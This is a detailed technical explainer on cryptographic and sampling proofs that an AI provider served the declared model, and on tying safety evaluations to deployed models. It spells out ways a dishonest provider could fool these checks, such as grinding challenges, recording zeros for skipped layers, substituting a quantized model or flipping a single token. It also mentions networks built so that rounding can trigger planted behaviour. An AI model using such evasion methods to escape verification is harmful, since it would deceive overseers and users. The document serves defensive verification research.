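|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked | The one after the window | All tokens of the reply | All tokens of the reply |
| Accepted token | The highest-scoring one | Any within set limits | The one the seed selects, or the highest-scoring one at temperature 0 |
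| Reply cut short | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A client could close part of this gap by demanding a default proof whose checked token is the marker that ends the reply. If the provider had cut the reply off at "The plan is safe", the model's top choice for the next token would have been "only", so the provider could not have produced this proof. A valid proof would confirm that the model would have ended the reply at that point, given the preceding text, but not that the model wrote that text.

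### Replies from an ordinary model

Providers normally run their models in floating point, which FlashProve doesn't support. Anthropic's team scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference against the integer model, and none matched its top token at every position. Ticong notes that the team did not run the full cryptographic check on these replies.

One would expect this result from the differences between the two versions. On two sets of text from WikiText-2, the integer model's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If mismatches occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing none. Text that a model has written itself may be easier to match than Wikipedia articles, but it would have had to be far easier for many of the 192 replies to pass.

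An honest provider therefore fails a strict check on practically every reply of ordinary length, so a failed check doesn't show that it swapped the model. It could use the looser policy, with limits wide enough to allow its own rounding differences, but those limits would also help a dishonest provider. Proving every reply takes too much computation, so a client would probably ask for proofs of a small sample. A dishonest provider could then serve a cheaper model's text and run the real model only when someone asks for a proof. Whether that text would pass depends on how closely the cheaper model resembles the real one and how wide the limits are.

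The other option is to serve the integer model itself, as a provider using Sable must. Solberg writes that Anthropic's team ran no benchmarks of the integer model on actual tasks, so the mismatch rates are the main evidence of how much the conversion changes.

A provider that keeps serving floating point and proves whatever it can would also have a privacy problem. Whether a proof exists for a particular reply depends on whether the two versions agreed, and that depends on the secret weights. A client who gets a reply but no proof learns that the top two candidates were probably close at some token, and can collect many such hints by sending many prompts. Song calculates that even if only about one proof in a million failed for numerical reasons, a client with about a million requests could tell the real service from one that leaks nothing. Zero knowledge doesn't prevent this, because it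 covers only the proofs a client receives.

### What the Lean proofs cover

A cryptographic protocol can fail because of a mistake in its security proof or in its code. Anthropic tried to rule out mistakes in the proof by using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is complete (honest proofs pass), sound (false claims fail except with tiny probability) and zero-knowledge.

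Song reports that the machine-checked theorems cover single requests, but the team has not yet formalized zero knowledge for batches. The speed of 110 tokens per second comes from batches of 24. A provider that wanted the formally proved guarantee that its weights stay secret would therefore have to prove requests one at a time, presumably at a lower speed.

The theorems about the protocol apply to running code only if the code follows the protocol. The team proved this for one program, a slow verifier written in Lean that accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier has no such proof. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but tests cannot rule out a rare malformed proof that one accepts and the other rejects. A client could use the fast verifier every day and the Lean one for disputes.

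The prover has no formal guarantee either, so people have to audit it. Its bugs mostly threaten the provider. If the verifier is correct, a faulty prover cannot make a false claim pass, but it can fail to prove true ones. It can also leak the weights. For example, if it uses the same random values in two proofs, an outsider could subtract one proof from the other to cancel out the random values.

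Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person must still judge whether the definitions describe the right thing. If the definition of soundness left out a condition, the theorem would still be true but the protection would be incomplete. The repository includes an interactive tool to help people read the statements. Human review matters more than usual here because, as ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports, Anthropic credits its own model, Claude, with the improvements that made the system fast.

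### What Anthropic wants it for

Anthropic proposes several uses. An outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one on sale, and a customer could confirm that a reseller hadn't swapped in a cheaper one. A company could detect an attacker who had broken into its servers and was altering replies. Regulators could require firms to serve only approved models, without seeing the weights. In the blog post that PYMNTS quotes, Anthropic also suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that limit how fast companies develop AI.

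A proof shows that an approved model could have produced a particular output. But a company could run other models for other customers, or for its own research, and never offer proofs for them, so a regulator would also need a complete record of what the company's computers were doing.

Another proposal is to let third parties prove claims about AI reviews. A developer could show that a leading cybersecurity model had checked its code, or a company could show that a model had approved its business plan. Here the party presenting the proof is the one with a reason to cheat. Greedy decoding stops that party from asking the same question 59 times and keeping the best answer, but they can still reword the question until the model approves. The default proof would also establish only that the model had produced one token, not that it had written the approval.

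FlashProve isn't ready for any of these jobs yet. Anthropic's researchers describe it as intermediate progress, not a finished tool, and the repository labels it an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports, citing TechCrunch, that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy it, although Anthropic has separately committed to a prototype for attributing its models' outputs to specific weights.

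## Proofs that check a random sample: FlashProve-Next and Sampled Layerwise Proofs

Sable and FlashProve prove every step of a model's computation, which takes tens of times as long as running the model. A provider can avoid most of that work by proving only a random sample of the steps. Cankaya's spot checks also use random sampling, but they select a few replies out of many, while the methods in this section select steps within a single reply.

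### Commit, draw, prove

The provider runs the model and records a trace of the values that pass between its operations. It divides the computation into pieces, commits to the trace with, for example, a Merkle root, and hands over the commitment. A challenge seed then determines which pieces to check. For each of them, the provider proves that the committed outputs follow from the committed inputs and weights.

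The provider must commit before the pieces are selected, because otherwise it could compute only those pieces properly and invent the rest. Once it has committed, it can't repair a bad piece that the seed selects. It also can't give two neighboring pieces different versions of the value that passes between them, because the commitment holds only one.

The sampling seed has to exist before the reply does, but the challenge seed has to stay unknown until the provider has committed.

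### How many pieces to check

Suppose a fraction s of the computation is bad. A randomly chosen piece is good with probability 1 − s, so k independent choices all miss the bad part with probability

$$(1-s)^k$$

If half of the computation is bad, ten random samples will all miss it about once in a thousand times. For a given bad fraction, this chance doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the reply, so a 10,000-token reply needs no more samples than a 100-token reply.

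A provider that derives its challenge with the Fiat–Shamir method can grind, though. Each new random salt in its commitment gives a different challenge, so it can search for one that picks only good pieces. Song, whose FlashProve-Next uses this method, allows a dishonest provider 2⁶⁴ attempts (about 18 billion billion) over the life of the service, and wants its total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. That requires

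$$2^{64}\,(1-s)^k \le 2^{-40}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \ge \frac{104 \ln 2}{-\ln(1-s)}$$

At s = 0.5 this gives 104 samples. Song reserves half of the permitted error for other ways the proof could fail, which raises the number to 105. The same calculation gives 205 at s = 0.3.

| Bad fraction that the guarantee covers | Samples per pool | Samples in all three pools | Approximate proving cost |
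|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 or more | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 or more | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 or more | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

FlashProve-Next draws its samples from three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the generated tokens, and the choices of those tokens. With a single pool, a bad reply to a long prompt would be hard to detect. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply 500, the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate the whole reply with a cheaper model and still do about 95% of the computation correctly.

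Most of the 105 samples are needed because the provider can retry. A provider with a single attempt would have a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing a check of 40 samples at s = 0.5.

### Checking floating-point arithmetic

Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026. It checks a model's floating-point computation, whereas Anthropic's FlashProve proves the computation of an integer model, which often doesn't match an ordinary floating-point service. The serving program runs in its usual number formats while a small addition records the inputs and outputs of its operations. After the reply ends, a separate program commits to this trace and builds the proof.

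Honest floating-point results vary, so each check needs a tolerance. With the three weights from the Sable example, 0.50, −0.23 and 0.11, and inputs 3, 5 and 2, the exact sum is 0.57. Storing this in bf16, a common 16-bit format, can introduce an error of up to one part in 256, here about 0.002, and the additions cause a much smaller error. FlashProve-Next computes the reference value inside the proof, adds up the possible rounding errors, and accepts any stored result within that distance of the reference. A provider that had compressed the weights to 0.5, −0.25 and 0.125 would get 0.50, which is far outside the bound.

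Song shows that one fixed tolerance can't replace these individual bounds. Adding 1,000 and −999.9 gives a small result, but the rounding errors can be as large as those of the big terms, so an honest provider's error may be very large relative to the result. An attacker could write prompts that cause such cases, and the honest provider would then fail to produce proofs.

Each check starts from the inputs that the serving program used, so errors from earlier operations don't build up. Song tried checking only the values that pass between layers, but the bound on the rounding error grew so much inside a layer that the check was useless. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the median bound was about 10⁸⁸ times the size of the change the layer makes. FlashProve-Next therefore records the inputs of every matrix multiplication, which is about seven times as much data as the values between layers.

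The bounds are correct only if the GPU's kernels stay within certain rounding limits. Hardware or kernel makers would publish these limits, and the provider commits to them along with the weights. If a kernel exceeds a limit, an honest proof fails, but a false proof doesn't become easier to make. A provider could choose looser limits than its hardware needs, so FlashProve-Next also sets a public cap on them.

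### Counting the bad work

A check that looks at one operation at a time will pass any operation whose recorded inputs and outputs are all zeros, because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. Song tested this on Qwen3-0.6B by skipping every other layer and recording zeros for the skipped work. This saved 38% of the computation, but the operations that failed their checks made up only 0.011% of it.

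FlashProve-Next closes the loophole by checking single operations but counting failures by larger units, such as the attention step of one layer. The zeros first appear in the normalization step before each skipped part, which fails its check because it turns nonzero values into zeros. A unit counts as entirely bad if any operation in it fails, or if any operation fails in the units that feed into it, up to three steps back. When it publishes the model, the provider commits to how much computation each operation takes, so it can't later claim that the skipped parts took little.

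Song reports inconsistent figures for the zero trick under this rule. The bad share is 98.7% in a table but 38% in the text, the same as the saving. The difference matters because the default threshold of 50% lies between them.

In the other tests on Qwen3-0.6B, all of the computation counted as bad under the rule, whether Song swapped in a different small model, stored the weights in 4 or 8 bits, simplified the weight matrices or dropped older context. Without the rule, quantization made 68% of the computation bad, because only the matrix multiplications failed. With checks only at layer boundaries, an 8-bit copy of the weights would have made just 3.3% bad.

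The guarantee does not cover some ways of saving work. For example, a provider could replace the model's internal values for the whole prompt with zeros above an early layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counted as bad. Song considers the attack too exotic to defend against and has not measured its effect on the answers.

The other saving is to ignore earlier tokens that barely affect the attention step. This changes the result by less than the rounding that the checks have to permit. In a test on Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens of context, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could have saved 52–55% of the computation. Recording one more number per attention step lowered this to 33–37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to ignore and would probably save less.

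### What the thresholds leave open

At the default thresholds, the guarantee covers only responses in which at least half of a pool is bad. Song notes that just under half of the computation, or just under half of the tokens, could therefore be wrong in every response without violating the guarantee.

Cheating on that scale would still rarely pass, because a proof succeeds only if every sampled piece is good. If 49% of a pool is bad, the chance that all 105 draws miss the bad pieces is about 2⁻¹⁰². Song's guarantee of one in a trillion ends at the threshold, and below it the protection weakens gradually. A provider with 10% of a pool bad would pass about once in 64,000 tries, which takes little time if each try means changing a salt. With 1% bad, it would pass on the first try 35% of the time.

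Changing even one token can matter. Suppose the declared model would open its answer about the plan with "No". The provider changes the first token to "Yes" and lets the real model write the other 199, which go on to justify the approval. Only one token in 200 is wrong, and 105 random draws miss it 59% of the time. If the sample includes it, the provider can try again. Sable proves every token, so it would reject this reply. Song aims at providers that save computing time, and this one has saved none.

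### What FlashProve-Next has proved so far

Song has complete proofs of replies for two small models.

| Model | Samples | Time to build the proof | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, challenge from a hash | 315 | 65 minutes | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, challenge from outside | 153 | 9.5 minutes | 8 MiB | 11 s |
| Qwen3-4B, challenge from outside | 6 | 4.6 minutes | 8 MiB | 7 s |

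Song built the 315-sample proof on a consumer graphics card and the others on a much larger one, so the times aren't directly comparable. That proof covered a 152-token exchange with a hidden prompt, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer, and took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. It also checked only one unit back for related failures, whereas the full rule checks three. The 153-sample version took about 100 times as long as generating the reply. Both ratios assume a server that handles one request at a time and would be higher for a busy server. To limit this overhead, Song proposes committing to every reply but proving at most 1% of them.

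The proof for Qwen3-4B shows that the method runs on a model of that size, but six samples offer little protection. Two of them check tokens, and a reply with half of its tokens wrong would pass both checks 25% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only one component, a set of matrix multiplications. That proof reveals the weights involved and isn't linked to the reply the service sent.

In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B with 12 samples, Song's verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest ones, including proofs with 4-bit weights, skipped layers and altered text.

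Song also looked for false rejections. Honest runs of two small models produced 392,928 pieces, and runs of five models on newer GPUs produced another 1.85 million, along with 1.96 million rows from other operations. None of these pieces or rows failed. Song's goal is at most one failed proof per million honest responses. Even if the 1.85 million pieces were independent, zero failures would only show that fewer than about one in 600,000 fails, and a single response needs hundreds of checks. Meeting the goal therefore depends on the mathematical bounds and on the kernels staying within them.

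By default, PyTorch, the software library used in the test, lets the GPU keep some running totals in 16 bits when it reads a long prompt. In Qwen3-0.6B, this kernel setting pushed three quarters of the results from two operations outside their bounds, by up to 31 times. An honest provider that left the default in place would fail its own proofs. Turning the setting off and calculating the logits in 32 bits fixes this, but it slowed vLLM by 1–3%.

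"Ordinary serving" therefore has some conditions. The provider also has to use Song's sampling rule, which slowed token generation by 4–7%, and record the trace. In tests on Qwen3-4B, the latest recording method reduced throughput by 1% for one short request and by 13% for eight long ones.

The faster prover needs about 100 GiB of ordinary memory even for Qwen3-0.6B, and Song hasn't finished the security analysis of its new components or the proof that it keeps secrets. Machine-checked proofs cover many parts of the protocol, but nothing yet links them to the prover's code. Each new type of chip also needs its own tests.

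### Proving a few chunks of a large model

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses much larger pieces and far fewer of them. Its method, Sampled Layerwise Proofs (SLP), cuts the model into chunks of about half a layer and commits to every value that passes from one chunk to the next. It always proves the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer, so the provider can't change the answer after committing. It also proves other chunks chosen at random. SLP builds on DeepProve's code and needs an integer model. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use SLP in its own inference network.

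To measure the savings, Lim and Yong proved the same short run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 47 chunks, at five settings. The last column of the table follows from how many chunks were picked at random from 45 candidates.

| Random chunks | Chunks proved | Time | Proof size | Chance of catching one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
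| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Proving 7 of the 47 chunks took 22.0% as long as proving them all and produced proofs 6.8% as large, but it catches a single bad chunk only 11% of the time. With about the same proving time, a provider could instead fully prove 22% of its replies, chosen at random after it has sent them, and this would catch a bad reply 22% of the time.

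Sampling chunks works better when the cheating is widespread. If 10 of the 45 candidates are bad, five random chunks include at least one of them 73% of the time, and if the provider has swapped the whole model, the first random chunk exposes it. Proving 22% of replies in full would catch either fault only 22% of the time. The two approaches are about equal when two chunks are bad, as happens when the provider invents one value between two otherwise honest chunks.

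Llama-2-70B has 163 chunks, of which Lim and Yong proved five: the two at the ends and three at random. If one particular chunk among the other 161 is bad, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Repeated audits raise the odds. Suppose a provider has the same fault in 100 audited responses, and each response gets its own independent challenge. The chance of catching it at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{3}{161}\right)^{100} \approx 85\%$$

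The chance of detecting cheating reaches 50% after 37 such audits and 95% after 160. A provider that cheats on a single response faces only one random draw.

The challenges have to be independent, but they aren't when SLP packs several requests into one proof to save time. Packing saves time because proving time depends mostly on the model's weights. Proving twelve requests together took 182 seconds, about 6.5 times faster than the estimate for separate proofs, but the requests share one draw of chunks, so they count as one audit.

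With such low odds of detection, deterrence depends on the size of the penalty. Lim and Yong calculate that if a cheating provider has a 3/161 chance of being caught on every response, the penalty has to be more than 54 times what it gains by cheating. If only one response in ten is audited, the factor is 537.

The 70B run shows that SLP can handle a large model, but not at a useful speed. Running the integer model took 13.5 hours, even with a context of at most eight tokens. Committing and proving took 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the 4.34 MiB proof in 46 seconds without needing the weights. The integer version of TinyLlama chose the same most likely token as the original at 85% of positions, but nobody has measured the agreement for the 70B version. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and they use test parameters that would let whoever generated those parameters forge a proof.

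Lim and Yong also caution that a model can be wrong even if each part is nearly correct. They cite Or Zamir, who built networks that are equivalent to ordinary ones but let small deviations at every layer steer the final result. This objection applies to FlashProve-Next too. Song doesn't claim that two runs within the rounding bounds give the same text, and excludes models with a planted backdoor that rounding differences can trigger.

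### Why the challenge has to come from outside

Sable can safely derive its challenges from a hash because a dishonest prover has only a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of success per attempt. When only a few random chunks are checked, a dishonest prover often succeeds on the first attempt. Lim and Yong tested this kind of cheating on GPT-2, with 25 chunks open to random selection. They invented one value in the middle of the computation, which spoiled two chunks. Checking ten random chunks would catch this 65% of the time. But when the challenge was derived from the prover's own commitment, the prover could keep changing the invented value and committing again until the selection missed both chunks. This took three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each, without rerunning the model. In the 70B setting, a provider with one bad chunk would succeed on the first attempt 98% of the time.

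A challenge that the prover can neither predict nor redraw stops this search. An auditor can send a random number once it has the commitment, or both sides can use a public beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at fixed times. Whichever they choose, the provider must have only one commitment on record for the request before the number exists. Lim and Yong list several ways to break this rule:

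- The provider registers many commitments for one request and later picks the one that suits the random number.
- It chooses which past value of the beacon to use.
- It claims that something failed and starts again under a new request number.

A provider can also refuse to answer after it sees an unfavorable challenge. No proof can prevent that, so the service has to record refusals and missed deadlines and decide how to penalize them. The SLP software accepts an outside challenge but doesn't include the service that would record the commitments.

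FlashProve-Next offers both methods, and needs 315 samples with a hash or 153 with an outside seed. For the outside seed, though, Song aims for an error of only one in a million and allows about a billion attempts. The server sends its commitment when the reply ends, and the client must store it before releasing the seed, because otherwise the provider could build a new trace to fit the seed. Anyone who checks the proof later, such as a court, also needs a record that the commitment came before the seed, because the client and the provider could have agreed on the seed beforehand.

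### Random paths through the network

In FlashProve-Next and SLP, the provider still has to build a cryptographic proof for each sampled piece. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, remove that step too, and the verifier does the sampled arithmetic itself. Their protocol treats a model as layers of nodes, each holding one number that depends on the nodes feeding into it:

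$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here φ is a simple fixed function and the w's are weights. The check then works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and sends the output with a commitment to every node's value. It has already committed to the weights.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, which picks one node in the output layer.
3. The provider opens that node's value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them. The verifier recalculates the node and compares.
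4. The challenge picks one of the nodes that fed into it, and the check repeats, layer by layer, back to the input.

The path has to run all the way back to the input because differences between two models tend to show up in the later layers. A single check at a random place could easily land in an early layer, where even a substitute model looks almost right. The input is also the only part of the trace the provider can't invent.

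For Llama-2-7B, the protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace and 12.4 milliseconds to check the proof. The older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof for the same model on the same computer and 2.4 seconds to check it. The new protocol's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM's, and it reveals some of the weights.

To gain speed, the protocol relies on a statistical assumption by Anchuri and colleagues that two models whose outputs differ substantially also differ in many of their internal values, so a random path is likely to cross the differences. They prove that if this holds, and if the path test can detect the differences, the protocol catches a provider that runs another model and submits that model's honest trace. They base the assumption on experiments that compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 text sequences.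 The average gap between the two grew from about 0.01 in the first block of layers to 0.27 in the last, and every gap was above 0.01. A provider trying to save money would be more likely to serve a compressed copy of the same model, which would probably be harder to distinguish from the original.

A provider could also invent a trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge one with gradient descent, the usual method for training models, but none of the roughly 3.5 million paths they checked came close to passing. These results rule out the attacks they tried, though better ones may exist.

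The protocol offers much less protection against a provider that changes a single node. A path visits only one node per layer, so in a layer of 4,096 nodes it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of landing on the altered one. A 50% chance of detection would take about 2,800 paths. At 3.4 MB each, they would add up to more than 9 GB of proof if they shared no data. In the plan example, the provider could run the right model and raise only the score for "Yes" in the output layer. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. They suggest their protocol for settings where audits are frequent and penalties are high.

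### What holding a trace proves

A passing proof shows that the provider holds a computation consistent with the committed model, at least in the sampled parts. It doesn't show which machine did the work. Song says the FlashProve-Next claim is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". A provider could serve a reply from one data center and compute the trace in another, or pay someone else to compute it.

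The proof also only loosely limits when the provider built the trace. Under FlashProve-Next, the client's nonce affects the token choices, so the provider can't have finished the trace before the request arrived. If the client receives the commitment at the end of the reply, the provider must also have finished the trace by then. Otherwise, the provider could build it weeks later, when somebody asks for a proof. Lim and Yong similarly note that when a service answers in floating point and later proves an integer version, the proof covers only the later run.

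Song argues that this doesn't help a provider save money, because computing a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much work as honest inference. But the shortcut that gets around activation fingerprints also works here. A provider could generate the reply with a 4-bit copy and the correct sampling seed, run the real model over the finished text once, which is faster than generating the text with that model, and commit to the resulting trace. The computation in the trace would be valid, but the reply would contain wrong tokens wherever the copy picked a different token from the real model.

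In Token-DiFR's tests, 4-bit copies disagreed with the full model on 7–8% of tokens. At that rate, 105 draws would miss every wrong token about once in 2,000 to 6,000 attempts, so a provider that takes its challenge from a hash could pass by retrying. With an outside seed and 51 draws, only one or two replies in a hundred would pass. Song lists unchecked text from a smaller model as a cheat to guard against, but a reply with 8% of its tokens wrong is well below the default threshold of 50%.

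A correct computation can also be small. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that even a complete, valid proof of correct inference doesn't establish how much computing the provider did. Lim and Yong don't claim that SLP establishes this, even when it proves every chunk.

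## From a safety evaluation to the deployed model

A passing check ties an output to a commitment, but the person holding the output usually wants to know something about the model behind it, such as whether anyone has tested it for safety. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model in March by submitting 1,000 dangerous building plans, and the model approves none of them. The developer releases the model in April. In June an engineer gets the answer "The plan is safe" from the developer's service, and the developer says that the tested version wrote it. The engineer can rely on the March result only if four things hold:

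- The weights that the evaluator tested match a commitment the developer has published.
- The hidden prompt and settings are the same as in the test.
- The answer came from that configuration.
- The record of answers is complete.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for such a chain at nine companies that sell access to their own models, using only public documents and ordinary API access.

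| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| Uses such a name in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that a reply came from the evaluated version | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company in the fourth row, and Abraham and Bucknall give it just partial credit. OpenAI's system card (a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks) for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but it doesn't specify which of the API's dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, OpenAI tested. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek documented ten releases of "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months.

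### The weights the evaluator tested

An evaluator who has the weights can compute the commitment and sign it together with the test scores. Most outside evaluators have only API access, so all they know about the model's identity is its name. Sending test questions through the API also reveals them to the developer, who might train on them by accident or on purpose.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried a way around both problems by running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave with one NVIDIA H100. Google sent in the weights, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, sent in encrypted questions from a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. In their procedure, each side checks the enclave's software before uploading anything, and code runs only after both have approved it. Google never saw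 the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. AVERI's staff judged the answers.

The pilot was designed for secrecy, but a similar setup could also tie the test to a model if the enclave hashed the weights, as in the *Attestable Audit* design, and the evaluator published the hash with the scores. Trask and colleagues do not describe such a hash. Their setup relies heavily on Google, whose services sign and check the attestation report. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's inference code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its measurement. The pilot did not cover models that need many machines.

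Some evaluation scores come from testing several sets of weights. Anthropic reports that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but a commitment to the released weights can't verify such a score.

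Publishing a hash is not difficult. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

### The hidden prompt and settings

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how a developer can change a model's behavior for some users without telling them. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable, a classifier would flag people using the model to develop frontier language models, and Anthropic would then silently degrade the answers. It could do this by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction), or making small fine-tuned changes to the model. After public criticism, Anthropic began visibly passing these requests to another model.

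Checking only the weights would miss a changed prompt or a steering vector. A replay with the published prompt could detect all three methods if they altered enough tokens. An evaluator whose questions never triggered the classifier would have tested only the normal service, so the results, though accurate, would not apply to the affected users.

The commitment has to cover the code that decides which users get which configuration, and every prompt and filter that code can choose. FlashProve-Next's commitment includes the hidden prompts, and an enclave could measure the rest. Only the provider can supply this evidence, and the evaluator has to test the model with the same filters that users will get. A user who reaches the model through another company may get different filters. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds content filtering by default that OpenAI's own service lacks.

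Providers also change their systems often. OpenAI's API can return a string called system_fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent a fixed prompt and seed to six model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. Replies from "gpt-4.1" carried 223 different strings. The most stable version, dated May 2024, produced 37, and the most common of these appeared in less than a fifth of the replies. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the string covers, so an engineer who sees it change can't tell whether the cause was something harmless, such as a different chip, or a new system prompt.

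If every change to a deployed model invalidated its safety evaluation, the evaluator would have to retest the model after each one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels of response instead. A large change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behavior would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a prompt or filter would require a log entry. They don't settle where the thresholds should be, and they acknowledge that a provider could tune its system to stay below them on known tests.

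### The answer in June

A signature or attestation for the engineer's answer must have been made in June. A replay or proof can come later, but only if the developer kept the prompt, the seed, the settings and, for an exact replay on ordinary kernels, the batch sizes.

"The plan is safe" is too short for Token-DiFR, which needs hundreds of tokens. The replay would therefore have to be exact, on a setup that the developer and the auditor agreed on beforehand, and the auditor would need the weights. FlashProve would avoid sharing the weights, but it doesn't support hidden prompts. For a closed model with a hidden prompt, an enclave that measures both the weights and the prompt looks like the most practical option, if the model fits on hardware that supports enclaves.

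If the developer doesn't cooperate, outsiders can only query the service and look for changes. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider that knows the test questions can tune a changed system to answer them as before. The provider's terms of service may also restrict such testing. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample either prohibit benchmarking or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

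### The answers that nobody shows

The engineer may have asked the same question many times and kept only the approval, and only a log of every request would reveal this. A developer can do the same with evaluations. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one company tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models, and then published the top scorer.

To prevent this, the evaluator could put each version's commitment in a public log before testing that version, and later publish a result for every entry. The developer would have to agree to this before it knew the scores. But the developer could still test other versions in private, or with an evaluator who doesn't use the log.

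The developer may also run copies of the model that never send anything to the log. *AViD Workshop 2026* summarizes a May 2026 workshop where one session discussed how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely, so that an auditor could later replay a sample. Random inspections might be enough for a single company under contract, but a government trying to hide a data center is a much harder case.

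### Anthropic's inference verification project

Anthropic has built part of this chain for internal use. In April 2026, according to its archive *Previous goals* (2026), it set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" that would sign outputs so they could be attributed to a specific set of weights. Anthropic worried that very sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals.

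The deadline for this prototype was September 30, 2026 from the start. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a separate project on isolated research environments from May 15 to September 30.

An October 19 update in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company has built a prototype that tests whether an output came from a given set of weights and works on its production inference. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company now calls the work "inference verification" because it believes the old name suggested a narrower method than it needs to be highly confident that nobody has altered the tokens.

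Signatures on internal traffic can reveal that tokens changed in transit between machines, but like AEX receipts, they can't show which weights produced those tokens. The check against the weights is the part relevant to the engineer's question, but the public roadmap doesn't explain how it works or how much traffic it covers.

Anthropic is also both the provider and the verifier here. This arrangement makes sense for a company worried about intruders, but it gives the engineer no evidence to check. The workshop summary, written before the prototype was finished, treats proving which version of a model is running as a promising early application because the same evidence could help developers detect insiders who tamper with a model and help auditors see whether old test results still apply. The participants' main doubts were about the overhead of cryptographic proofs, differences between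 honest runs, and the limits of current secure hardware.

### Evidence from a rival's data center

The workshop also considered a more ambitious use, verifying compliance with international agreements on AI. Several leaders of AI companies have said that a collective slowdown might be needed, but each company or country would want evidence that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines what providing that evidence would take. One rule it considers would bar developers from deploying a frontier model widely until they have tested it for risks such as helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction.

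Verifying such a rule would require four checks:

- The declared models really produced the declared outputs.
- Those models pass the required tests.
- The declared data centers do no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centers.

A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. If inspectors detected false outputs 99% of the time but hidden data centers only 10% of the time, the country would build a hidden data center, and better proofs of individual outputs would not stop it.

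Baker and colleagues consider having AI chips sign a certificate for each piece of work, with permanent startup software that prevents the owner from skipping or deleting certificates. But the suspected country would own the chips and control the building, and might also have designed the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt current hardware could withstand such an owner. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Fixing a flaw in the hardware itself could mean replacing the chips, and they estimate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

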